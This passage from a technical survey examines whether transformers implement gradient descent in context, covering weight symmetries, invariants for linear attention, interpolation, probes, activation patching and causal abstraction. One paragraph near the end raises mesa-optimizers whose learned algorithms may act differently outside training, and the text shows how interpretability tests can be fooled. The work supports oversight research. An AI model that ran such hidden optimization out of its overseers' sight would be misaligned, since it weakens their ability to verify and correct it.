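and choose the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total. This finds partners, but averaging the separate matrices also requires aligning the bases of keys and queries, which Tran and colleagues say the method overlooks. For instance, a head with $W_K=W_Q=I$ and one with $W_K=W_Q=-I$ have the same key-query product, and their averaged matrices are zero. Without softmax the cost also depends on $\lambda$, so even the pairing can come out wrong.

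For softmax heads without rotary encodings, the matching becomes complete if we first add up the value-output products of all heads that share a key-query product, then delete every head whose total is zero. The remaining heads cannot cancel one another, so two layers compute the same function on sequences of all lengths exactly when their lists of remaining pairs of products agree up to order. With trained weights, we still have to decide when two key-query products count as equal. When attention scores are small, this decision has little effect on the predictions but can change the list considerably.

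### A complete invariant for linear attention

Linear heads can be mixed, so matching them one to one cannot work in general. We need a quantity that depends on the layer as a whole. Entry $a$ of the vector that the layer adds to token $j$ is

$$\sum_{b,c,d}F_{abcd}\,G_{bc}\,(e_j)_d,\qquad F_{abcd}=\sum_h \big(W_{PV}^{(h)}\big)_{ab}\big(W_{KQ}^{(h)}\big)_{cd},$$

where $G=\sum_i e_ie_i^\top$ as before. $F$ is a table with four indices, the sum over heads of the tensor product of $W_{PV}$ and $W_{KQ}$. Its middle indices $b$ and $c$ are summed against $G$, and $G_{bc}=G_{cb}$, so only the average over the two orders of $b$ and $c$ affects the output:

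$$\bar F_{abcd}=\tfrac12\big(F_{abcd}+F_{acbd}\big).$$

Two linear layers agree on all inputs exactly when their tables $\bar F$ agree. If the tables agree, so do the outputs, because the weights enter the output only through $\bar F$. Conversely, suppose the outputs agree on every sequence of two tokens $u$ and $v$, and let $D$ be the difference between the tables. At token $u$, we have

$$\sum_{b,c,d}D_{abcd}\,(u_bu_c+v_bv_c)\,u_d=0\quad\text{for all }u\text{ and }v.$$

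Setting $v=0$ shows that the terms in $u$ alone add up to zero, so $\sum D_{abcd}\,v_bv_cu_d=0$. Setting $u$ to each unit vector in turn leaves, for every $a$ and $d$, a quadratic form in $v$ that vanishes for all $v$. Its matrix is symmetric in $b$ and $c$, and a symmetric matrix with a vanishing quadratic form is zero, so $D=0$. (If the test token supplies no key or value, one example and one test token are enough.) The theorem of Henry and colleagues covers a single head, whereas this result holds for any number of heads, even if the two layers have different numbers. A residual connection adds the same tokens to both outputs, so it doesn't affect the result.

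The known symmetries all leave $\bar F$ unchanged. Rescaling by $\lambda$ cancels in every product of an entry of $W_{PV}$ with an entry of $W_{KQ}$. If we mix the heads by an invertible matrix $T$, it cancels with its inverse in the sum over heads. For a head of rank one, with $W_{PV}=hv^\top$ and $W_{KQ}=kq^\top$, the entries of $F$ are $h_av_bk_cq_d$. The swap exchanges $v$ and $k$, which doesn't affect $\bar F$ because $\bar F$ averages over the order of $b$ and $c$.

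In the running example, index 1 stands for the input and index 2 for the label. The construction has a single nonzero entry, $F_{2211}=-0.1$, and the swapped layer has $F_{2121}=-0.1$. In both cases $\bar F_{2211}=\bar F_{2121}=-0.05$. The two mixed heads each contribute $-0.05$ to $F_{2211}$, and their contributions to $F_{2221}$, $-0.05$ and $+0.05$, cancel.

The next table compares five single-head layers with the construction. It gives two distances for each layer, one for the two products together and one for $\bar F$, both as percentages of the construction's norm.

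| Layer | Prediction | Distance between products | Distance between $\bar F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled by $\lambda=5$ | 0.4 | 398% | 0% |
| Rescaled by $\lambda=-1$ | 0.4 | 200% | 0% |
| Inputs and labels swapped | 0.4 | 141% | 0% |
| $W_{PV}$ set to zero | 0 | 10% | 100% |
| Sign of $W_{PV}$ reversed | −0.4 | 20% | 200% |

The distance between products ranks the layers in the wrong order. All three equivalent layers are further from the construction than both the layer that predicts nothing and the layer that performs gradient ascent.

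With ten-dimensional inputs and one output, $\bar F$ has 7,986 independent entries, of which only 660 affect predictions on regression prompts. In the construction, ten of these 660 equal $-\eta/(2N)$ and the rest are zero. Anyone who has the weights of a trained linear layer, with any number of heads, can check whether its 660 entries match these values without aligning anything.

If $\bar F$ agrees in every layer of two networks with residual connections, the networks compute the same function. A mismatch in some layer does not show that the functions differ, because two networks can apply the same gradient steps in different orders and still compute the same function.

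$\bar F$ contains the same information as the layer's function, so it cannot show which token weights the layer used. The construction gives the two examples the scores $0.5$ and $1$, the swapped layer $1$ and $1.5$, and the first of the mixed heads $1.5$ and $2.5$, yet $\bar F$ is the same for all three layers. No comparison that respects all the symmetries can determine whether a layer weights labels by inputs or the reverse, or how many heads contribute to its output. If we know that the layer has only one head, and one of its products has rank two or more, the function fixes the scores up to a common factor. Otherwise the scores depend on the particular weights, and we have to measure them in the network.

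### Testing the function directly

Symmetries do not affect tests on the layer's outputs, such as sensitivities, predictions on unusual prompts and repeated application. For many networks, these are also the only tests available. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network of twelve layers with four linear heads each and feed-forward blocks in between. Nobody has a usable list of symmetries for this network. Its behaviour closely resembled twelve steps of GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the claim that such networks approximate GD++ as a hypothesis.

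If a network is linear in the test input, its sensitivity on a prompt determines its predictions for every test input on that prompt. Otherwise, the sensitivity describes the function only near the test input where it was measured.

A high cosine between a model's sensitivity and that of gradient descent is evidence for gradient descent only if other algorithms would score lower. With ten noiseless examples and Gaussian inputs in ten dimensions, the weight vector after one gradient step and the least-squares weight vector have a typical cosine of about $0.69$ (the average inner product divided by the product of the root-mean-square lengths). For the plain gradient step and the centred one that pairs of softmax heads approximate, it is about $0.97$. A model whose cosine with gradient descent is $0.95$ would therefore match it less closely than the centred step does, even though the centred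 step computes a different function. Reports of such cosines should include the values for rival algorithms, tuned as carefully as gradient descent.

Comparing losses is a weaker test than comparing predictions. If two methods both have a mean squared error of $0.2$, their predictions can still differ by a mean square of up to $0.8$, because their errors may point in opposite directions. A single softmax head and its sign-reversed version have the same average loss but compute different functions. Von Oswald and colleagues plot losses in their tests on inputs outside the training range, so the prediction and sensitivity differences they measured on ordinary prompts are better evidence of a match.

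Other random seeds are an equally important baseline, as one of their experiments illustrates. Each prompt contained ten points from a sine wave with random amplitude and phase. The network embedded each point in 40 dimensions, transformed it with a feed-forward block of 160 hidden neurons, and then applied one linear attention layer. As a control, they trained the same network with the attention layer fixed to the construction, so that the layer takes one gradient step on a linear model of the transformed inputs. The two networks made nearly identical predictions both before and after the attention layer.

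However, both networks started with the same weights in the embedding and the feed-forward block. Part of the resemblance may come from this shared start, and we can't estimate how much from this experiment. Training both kinds of network from several seeds would help answer that. If trained networks differ from the control no more than they differ from one another, the control describes them as well as any single algorithm could. If networks from different seeds differ widely before the attention layer, the shared start explains much of the original agreement there.

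The result of applying a layer repeatedly also depends on entries of $\bar F$ that do not affect a single prediction. Repeated application can therefore refute the claim that the layer revises the examples' labels as gradient descent does, while a single prediction cannot.

### Averaging the weights

The result of the interpolation test depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights we average, so it does not test the function alone. Theus and colleagues and Tran and colleagues measure the barrier, which is the largest amount by which the loss at any point on the straight line between two sets of weights exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the two end losses. von Oswald and colleagues tested only the midpoint.

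A small error in alignment has little effect. If two equivalent linear heads differ by a factor $\lambda$ of $1.1$, the output of the averaged head is $0.2\%$ too large, and for $\lambda=2$ it is $12.5\%$ too large. But a wrong sign cancels the output, so it can cause a barrier in an otherwise perfect match. In larger transformers, Tran and colleagues found that whether two independently trained networks have a low barrier after alignment depends strongly on the type of position encoding.

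A zero loss barrier between two layers does not show that they compute the same function. Suppose two linear attention layers have the same $W_{KQ}$ but different $W_{PV}$. The output is linear in $W_{PV}$, so the layer with averaged weights predicts the average of the two layers' predictions. Under squared error, the loss of this averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the two layers' losses, so the barrier is zero whatever the two layers compute.

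In the running example, learning rates of $0.2$ and $0.6$ give weights of $0.8$ and $2.4$, which both have a loss of $0.85$ on the examples. Averaging the two layers gives a learning rate of $0.4$, which reaches the best weight, $1.6$, and a loss of $0.05$. The test succeeds even though the layers make different predictions, $0.4$ and $1.2$. An average that performs better than both layers is a sign that they differ. The test therefore also needs a check that the two layers and their average give the same predictions.

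Training the alignment can itself make interpolation succeed. Theus and colleagues start from weight matching, then train the alignment to lower the task loss of the interpolated networks. They report that interpolation improves further when the alignment no longer has to preserve the function exactly. This is sensible for producing a good merged network, but treating the result as evidence that two networks use the same algorithm requires a control, such as applying the same procedure to two networks known to compute different things.

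### Gradients with respect to the weights

Researchers often use the size of a gradient to decide which heads matter, and might use it to find the head that performs a gradient step. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that this measure depends on the choice of weights. Multiplying a head's $W_Q$ by $c$ and dividing its $W_K$ by $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged, but it divides the gradient with respect to $W_Q$ by $c$ and multiplies the gradient with respect to $W_K$ by $c$. If both gradients start with norm $1$, then $c=5$ raises their joint norm from $1.41$ to $5.00$.

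We can choose $c$ separately for each head, and the joint norm has no upper limit, so we can put the heads in any order by raising their norms one after another. Kim proves this for any set of heads with nonzero gradients.

Kim also measured the effect in trained models by rescaling each network, checking that its outputs were numerically the same, and ranking the heads again. In 66 tests on language classifiers, a median of one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. Kim then used each ranking to remove the 22 lowest-ranked heads from a sentiment classifier. The two sets of removed heads differed by four, but one pruned network classified 94.84% of the validation sentences correctly and the other 50.92%, which is about as good as guessing.

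This was the largest difference in 14 such pruning tests, and Kim chose the rescalings. In the eight public models Kim examined, factors between $0.84$ and $1.08$ were enough to balance queries with keys and values with output projections, so ordinary training had left only mild imbalances. But rankings changed even under the mildest rescalings tested, and some compression methods routinely rescale weights.

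Gradients with respect to the network's input depend only on the function the network computes, not on which weights compute it. The sensitivities measured by von Oswald and colleagues are input gradients. For gradients with respect to weights, Kim proposes either balancing the paired matrices before measuring or using scores in which the factors cancel. These remedies restored identical decisions in every test.

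For linear attention they are not sufficient, because mixing heads changes what each head computes. In the earlier example, removing the second head before mixing has no effect, because that head contributes nothing. After mixing, removing it changes the prediction from $0.4$ to $0.525$.

### Two circuits for modular addition

A comparison can also start from the rival algorithms and look for a quantity on which they differ. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, did this for networks that add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59. In some of their networks, the numbers lie on circles, so that $a$ becomes the point $E_a=(\cos wa,\sin wa)$ for some frequency $w$. The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates. The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points and works out the answer from the direction of their midpoint. The score (logit) for a candidate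 answer $c$ is then

$$\cos w(a+b-c)\quad\text{for the clock},\qquad \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}2\big|\,\cos w(a+b-c)\quad\text{for the pizza}.$$

On a twelve-hour clock face, $6+7$ and $10+3$ both give $1$. The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of $1$ for both sums. The pizza algorithm gives it $0.97$ for $6+7$ and $0.26$ for $10+3$, because $10$ and $3$ are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre.

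Zhong and colleagues derived two measures from this. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to $E_a$ and $E_b$. It is one for the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the two points. Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the correct logits among inputs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by the standard deviation among all inputs. It is zero for an exact pizza algorithm. They compared a network with fixed uniform attention to one with trained attention.

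| | Uniform attention | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first network runs the pizza algorithm and the second the clock.

The measures separate the two networks, but the second network's values do not fit an exact clock. Under the clock formula, the two gradients are unit vectors at the angles $w(c-b)$ and $w(c-a)$, so their cosine is $\cos w(a-b)$, which averages to zero over all pairs, whereas the second network scored 33%. An exact clock also gives every correct answer the same logit, so both standard deviations are zero and distance irrelevance is undefined. The network's value of $0.85$ therefore describes how it departs from an exact clock.

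The two measures also respond differently to a change of weights. Distance irrelevance uses only logits, so no symmetry affects it, but it cannot tell apart two mechanisms with the same logits. Gradient symmetricity uses the embeddings, which are internal to the network. If we change their basis by a matrix $C$ and the later weights compensate, both gradients are multiplied by $C^{-\top}$. Equal gradients stay equal, so a value of one is meaningful in any basis. Lower values are not. Two perpendicular gradients, for example, acquire a cosine of $0.995$ when

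$$C^{-\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Zhong and colleagues use high symmetricity only to rule out the clock algorithm, and low distance irrelevance to identify the pizza algorithm. They define the pizza algorithm by its pattern of logits rather than by the circuit that produces them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they verified the pizza algorithm's central nonlinear step by listing its outputs for all inputs, but did not work out how the network computes it.

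Later work disputes that there are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports low-level differences between the networks but finds that both carry out the same abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons of the first feed-forward layer by frequency, and examined the inputs to a whole group at once. In a group from each network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as they do when a network adds two points on a circle. The supposed clock network therefore contained the disc that is characteristic of the pizza algorithm.

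This is strong evidence against the label "clock", in line with the 33% above. It is weaker evidence that the two networks are the same in every respect, because their gradients and logits still differ. The findings may be compatible, since a gradient describes behavior at embeddings that belong to none of the 59 numbers, while the disc consists only of points the network produces.

Two further results from Zhong and colleagues show why such measures need baselines. When they restricted the uniform-attention network to one circle of embeddings, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, but the clock formula still explained 75%. A researcher who had tested only the clock formula could have mistaken 75% for partial confirmation. Also, only 34% of their trained one-layer networks had circular embeddings. Neither formula applies to most of the others, so a measure built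 to separate the two algorithms would assign many networks to one of them by default. Similarly, a comparison between gradient descent and ridge regression can assign a network to gradient descent because it is the closer match, even if the network implements neither.

The table lists each comparison with the changes that leave it unchanged and the conclusions it allows.

| Comparison | What leaves it unchanged | What it can refute | What it cannot show |
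|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw weights | No symmetry in general | That the weights are identical | Whether the functions differ |
| $W_{KQ}$ and $W_{PV}$ of each head | Invertible matrices within a head | That two active softmax heads compute the same function | Whether linear heads differ by more than a rescaling |
| Products after fixing $\lambda$ | Also rescaling of a linear head | That two linear heads compute the same function, unless both products have rank one | Whether layers with mixed heads are equivalent |
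| Heads matched one to one | Also the order of heads | That two softmax layers compute the same function, once duplicate and idle heads are merged or removed | Whether layers with mixed linear heads are equivalent |
| The table $\bar F$ | Every symmetry of one linear layer | That two linear layers compute the same function | Which scores or heads a layer used |
| Predictions and sensitivities | Every symmetry | That two networks agree on the tested prompts | Agreement on other prompts, or the mechanism |
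| Repeated application | Every symmetry of the layer | That two layers revise the tokens in the same way | How a layer computes the revision |
| Interpolation | Only the symmetries that the alignment removes | That the aligned weights are equal | Whether the functions are equal |
| Gradients with respect to weights | Not even rescaling within a head | Nothing about the function | Which head matters |
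| Gradient symmetricity | Rotations of the embeddings; a value of one survives any change of basis | That a network is an exact clock | That it is a pizza |
| Distance irrelevance | Everything that preserves the logits | That the correct logits depend only on $a-b$ | Which circuit produces the logits |

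## Can interventions on activations single out one algorithm?

Taking gradient steps of size $0.1$ and $0.2$ in either order gives the same predictions, so only measurements inside the network can show which step came first. Researchers can read the activations, or change them and observe the effect on the output.

### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations, while the network's weights stay fixed. Akyürek and colleagues used probes to look for the moment vector $r=\sum_i y_ix_i$ and the least-squares weight vector in a transformer trained on four-dimensional regression. In the running example, where the data are $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, these are $8$ and $1.6$. Each probe learned which token positions to read and how to turn their activations into the target.

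The probes recovered both quantities from deep layers but not from the input layer. The moment vector became readable around layer 7 of 16 and the weights around layer 12, as expected if the network computes the weights from the moment vector. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the network seems to encode both quantities nonlinearly, unlike the constructions in the same paper. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on labels that all came from one fixed weight vector, so it could predict them without learning from the prompt. Probes recovered the moment vector much less accurately from this network.

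A nonlinear probe can do some of the computing itself. Once a token holds both $x_i$ and $y_i$, the probe could multiply them and add the products, $2$ and $6$, to get $8$, even if the network never does. The probe's failure at the input layer doesn't rule this out, because inputs and labels are in separate tokens there. The control helps, but when a network can ignore its examples, training also puts little pressure on it to keep them in its activations.

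A network may compute a quantity without its output depending on it. Even if this network's output did depend on both quantities, that would not single out gradient descent, because the other candidate algorithms also use $r$ and approach the same weights on noiseless prompts. A quantity that differs between the candidates would be a more informative target, and testing whether the network uses it requires changing its value.

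### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, researchers run the network on a source input and record some of its activations. They then run it on a base input, replacing the same activations with the recorded ones, and observe the output. A hypothesis about the algorithm predicts this output.

A network that computes XOR outputs $1$ if exactly one of its two input bits is $1$. One algorithm for this computes "at least one" and "both", then outputs $1$ if the first holds and the second does not. On the base input $(1,1)$, the two conditions hold, so the output is $0$. On the source input $(0,1)$, "both" is $0$. Inserting this value into the algorithm's base run should change the output to $1$. If some group of neurons carries "both", patching in that group's activations from the source run should have the same effect on the network.

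Causal abstraction generalizes this test. It represents an algorithm as a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and maps every variable to part of the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if each intervention on its variables changes its output in the same way as the corresponding intervention on the activations changes the network's output. In practice, researchers try many pairs of base and source inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree.

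### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether more than one explanation of the same network can get a perfect score. They trained networks with two small hidden layers on Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation.

A network with three neurons in each hidden layer, trained on XOR, was searched in two ways. The first search deleted parts of the network and checked whether the rest still computed XOR. It found 85 circuits (subnetworks) with zero error. Assigning logic gates to each circuit's neurons gave an average of 535.8 consistent assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in total. The second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could carry their intermediate variables. Both algorithms reached perfect intervention accuracy,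 with 159 different minimal mappings in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are lower bounds because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the components. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

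Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. In two of them, the first layer computes "not both" and "neither", and they differ only in whether a later neuron takes the OR of these signals or copies "not both". Since "neither" implies "not both", the OR and the copy give the same value on all four inputs. A patch could separate them. If we insert the value of "neither" from the input $(0,0)$ into a run on $(1,1)$, the OR becomes $1$ while the copy stays at $0$. Both readings passed, so the search for gates cannot have tested this combination.

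Interventions also ruled out most of the candidate formulas, but did not single one out. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR on the same network, and only four had a valid mapping.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to transformers trained on regression. XOR on exact bits has four inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and source. With only two possible outputs, a wrong algorithm can easily match by chance. In regression, an algorithm has to predict a real number for each patch, and the number of prompts is unlimited. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several functions at once, up to four. Learning a new regression problem in every prompt might constrain a network in a similar way.

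Transformers, however, are much larger. When Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that small networks may not be representative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. In linear attention, mixing heads provably gives many ways to divide the work among the heads without changing the output, so there we don't need to extrapolate from small networks.

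### What a flexible map can match

A network may spread a variable over many neurons instead of storing it in a separate group of them. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and co-authors, allows for this. It passes the activations through an invertible map, usually a linear one, exchanges some of the resulting coordinates between two runs, and applies the inverse map. The map is trained by gradient descent so that the patched network agrees with the algorithm as often as possible.

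Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test becomes empty. If the map may be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, for interventions whose values come from actual inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- there are at most countably many inputs;
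- the activations of every layer determine the input;
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

If a network's activations determine its input, they also determine every variable that any algorithm computes from that input. An unrestricted map from activations to variables can therefore recover the variables of any hypothesized algorithm. When a patch gives those variables a new combination of values, the map can send that combination to activations that happen to produce the required output. The agreement between network and algorithm then comes from the map and is no evidence of how the network works.

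Sutter and colleagues trained such maps successfully even for networks that could not do the task. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. In this task, a text introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model must complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, models with random weights reached 100% intervention accuracy. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

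The flexible maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences contained names missing from the maps' training data. Testing on inputs that differ substantially from the training data can therefore expose some false matches. Sutter and colleagues compare the situation to an older debate about probes, in which more complex probes decoded more and researchers never agreed on how to choose the right complexity. Their results incline them to trust linear maps, but they admit that they have no formal argument for doing so.

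### What finite experiments can certify

Even with a fixed map, an experiment includes only so many interventions. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims about a mechanism such an experiment can establish. Suppose that we want to assert a claim with a probability of at most $\alpha$ of being wrong. Let $\theta$ be the true mechanism, let $\theta'$ run over the mechanisms for which the claim is false (and their limits), and let $P^a_\theta$ be the distribution of outcomes when we perform action $a$, for instance a particular patch. If a fraction $w_a$ of the trials uses action $a$, the information distance is

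$$D^*(\theta)=\max_w\,\inf_{\theta'}\,\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ is the average evidence that one trial gives for $\theta$ over $\theta'$. $D^*$ is therefore the average evidence per trial, under the best mix of trials, against the false alternative that is hardest to exclude. If $D^*=0$, no valid procedure asserts the claim with probability above $\alpha$, however many trials it uses. If $D^*>0$, a valid procedure that eventually asserts the claim with probability one needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average, and an adaptive experiment approaches this bound as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

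For instance, He, Wu and colleagues built a network with feedback and a chain without feedback that have identical input-output behaviour at a chosen delay. No number of input-output trials can distinguish them, but recordings of a single internal unit give odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Prompts alone also can't distinguish the two orders of gradient steps, because the information distance between them is then zero.

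They then applied the theory to circuit size, the smallest number of components that carry the answer. To test whether components carry the answer, they measured how often the network gave the answer for the source input when those components took their values from the source run. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far is odd. Each network had six hidden units and reached 100% accuracy. With a required success rate of 90%, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

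The language model GPT-2 small needed three attention heads for indirect object identification, while five retrained models with the same architecture needed two each. In each of the five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough. So searching for the smallest circuit can single out one set of components, though it didn't in the networks of Méloux and colleagues. But this search doesn't tell us what the two heads compute.

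The sizes depend heavily on the threshold. The best three heads of GPT-2 small succeeded 90.5% of the time, and the best pairs in two of the retrained models succeeded 90.5% and 90.7% of the time. With a threshold of 91%, GPT-2 small would need four of the candidate heads, and those two models would need three. The five retrained models also share a training recipe that differs from GPT-2 small's, so chance differences between training runs may not explain why GPT-2 small needed three heads and they needed two. At a threshold of 95%, however, some models that differ only in their random seed need two heads and others need three.

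The number of interventions needed to certify a claim also grows with the inverse square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold. Certifying that three heads are enough in GPT-2 small took a median of about 94,000 interventions, compared with 391 for a retrained model whose best pair succeeded 97.5% of the time. Researchers usually estimate success rates on one batch of prompts and choose the circuit size from those estimates. With 100 prompts, this procedure accepted claims 38% of the time when they were false by half a percentage point. The work is a recent preprint, so its proofs and counts still need independent checks.

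### A patching test for gradient descent

Before experimenting on the network, we can work out what effect a patch should have if the network implements gradient descent. The variables to specify are the residual labels (the errors that remain) after each layer. The construction stores these in the label positions of the example tokens.

Let the base prompt be the running example with test input $0.5$. The source prompt has the same inputs but doubled labels, $4$ and $6$. We run the network on the source prompt, record the examples' residual labels $r_i'$ after the first layer, and insert them at the same point in the base run. The test token keeps its own value. If the layers take steps of size $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, the network should predict

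$$\Big(\frac{\eta_1}{N}\sum_i y_ix_i+\frac{\eta_2}{N}\sum_i r_i'x_i\Big)\,x_{\text{test}} .$$

With steps of $0.1$ and then $0.2$, the residual labels from the source are $3.2$ and $4.4$. The first layer contributes a weight of $0.4$ and the second contributes $0.1\times(3.2+8.8)=1.2$, so the prediction is $1.6\times0.5=0.8$. In the opposite order, the residual labels are $2.4$ and $2.8$, the contributions are $0.8$ and $0.4$, and the prediction is $0.6$. The table also includes other patches after the first layer.

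| Patch after the first layer | Prediction with steps 0.1, then 0.2 | Prediction with steps 0.2, then 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Examples' residual labels from the source | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Examples' labels set to zero | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Examples' labels set back to 2 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All label positions from the source, including the test token's | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Two of the four patches cannot distinguish the orders. If we restore the original labels, the second layer takes a fresh step on them, and the two contributions add up, so their order has no effect. If we also patch the test token, we replace everything that differs between the prompts and get the source's prediction. The wrong order would therefore match the results of these two patches perfectly.

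Patching also shows whether the network uses the residual labels. If the second layer ignored the labels revised by the first, a probe would still recover the right values, but replacing them would leave the prediction at $0.5$.

The same patch can distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method even when they make the same prediction. Two gradient steps of size $0.2$ and one Newton iteration both predict $0.6$ on the base prompt. After the patch, gradient descent predicts $0.8$. A network that runs Newton's method on the inputs and reads the labels only at the end predicts $1.2$, because its label positions still hold $4$ and $6$ when we copy them from the source run.

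A trained network will not match these numbers exactly. Suppose its predictions differ from the algorithm's by independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $0.2$, and we repeat the test on prompts that separate the two orders equally well. The difference between $0.8$ and $0.6$ gives $0.2^2/(2\times0.2^2)=0.5$ nats of information per trial, while the patch that restores the original labels gives none. At $0.5$ nats per trial and $\alpha=0.05$, the bound of He, Wu and colleagues comes to about six trials.

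This calculation compares only two mechanisms. The claim that a network takes steps of exactly $0.1$ and $0.2$ is false for networks with steps arbitrarily close to these values, so its information distance is zero and noisy experiments can never certify it. A claim that allows a range of step sizes, such as "the first step is shorter than the second", can have a positive distance. The experimenter should therefore declare the tolerance in advance, along with the variables.

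The map also has to be declared in advance, because a flexible one could make the wrong order pass. Suppose the network takes steps of $0.2$ and then $0.1$. After the first layer, the examples' labels are $1.2$ and $1.4$, and the test token's stored prediction is $0.4$, so $R=\sum_i r_ix_i=4$. We choose a map that adds $0.1Rx_i$ to each label and subtracts $0.1Rx_{\text{test}}$ from the stored prediction. The new coordinates are $1.6$, $2.2$ and $0.2$, which are the values for the opposite order. If we exchange the labels in these coordinates and map back, the network predicts $0.8$, the value expected under the wrong hypothesis.

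For prompts with these inputs, the map is invertible and linear, though not a rotation, and it works for every choice of labels. It succeeds because the patch also raises the test token's stored prediction from $0.4$ to $0.6$, although the hypothesis concerned only the examples' labels. A map that recodes these labels among themselves and leaves the test token unchanged cannot do this. With such a map, exchanging all the recoded labels is the same as exchanging all the original ones, so the prediction is $0.6$.

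When researchers feed the tokens directly into the first layer, as in the regression experiments with linear attention, they know where the labels should be and do not have to fit a map. If the network has a learned embedding, they have to find the labels first. A cautious procedure would be to fit a linear map that treats each token separately, test it on prompts with different inputs and label scales, and apply the same fit to an untrained network as a control.

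Patching would still miss some differences. A patch after the second of five layers shows which two step sizes come first, but not the order within the first two or the last three, so $2!\times3!=12$ of the 120 possible orders would give the same result. Patching after each of the first four layers would determine the complete order. No patch between layers can distinguish two layers that update the tokens in the same way, such as a layer and the same layer with its heads mixed. Patching individual heads would distinguish them, but gradient descent doesn't specify what individual heads should do.

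Patching the labels can also fail to show that two networks process the inputs differently. For example, a GD++ network could take a step of $0.1$ and halve all the inputs in its first layer, then take a step of $0.8$ in its second. On prompts with the inputs of the running example, it responds to every patch in the table exactly like the plain network with steps of $0.1$ and $0.2$. But if we restore the original inputs after the first layer, the plain network still predicts $0.5$, while the GD++ network predicts $1.4$. This trade-off between input changes and learning rates is one suspected cause of the failed interpolation test for five layers, and patching the inputs could check this.

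### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic view that several valid explanations are no problem as long as each lets us predict and control what the network does. They point to a dispute over distributed alignment search. Makelov and co-authors had warned that patching can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and co-authors replied, among other things, that the explanation was still useful for prediction and manipulation. Physics has a similar case in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Choosing the simplest explanation is a less convincing solution, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one additional node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different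 explanation.

The pragmatic view works well for mixed heads. Both descriptions of such a layer give the same prediction on every prompt and after every patch between layers, so someone who intervenes only between layers doesn't need to choose one. The view works less well for the order of the steps. Someone who stopped after the first layer to save computation would expect a prediction of $0.2$ under one order and $0.4$ under the other, and only one of these would be right. Whether two explanations are interchangeable for control therefore depends on which interventions we have in mind.

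This is a reasonable standard when the purpose is known in advance. But the worry about mesa-optimizers concerns situations that training did not cover. Two explanations that have passed the same tests so far may still give different predictions there, as the plain and centred gradient steps do once the inputs have a common offset. It is then better to run an experiment that distinguishes the two explanations than to choose the more convenient one.

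## How far do these tests reach in pretrained language models?

A patching test for gradient descent requires the experimenter to know where the network stores the labels and what each layer should do to them. Nobody knows either in advance for a pretrained language model. Its weights also have different symmetries from those of plain attention, because current architectures add rotary position encodings, shared keys and normalization.

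### The symmetries of current architectures

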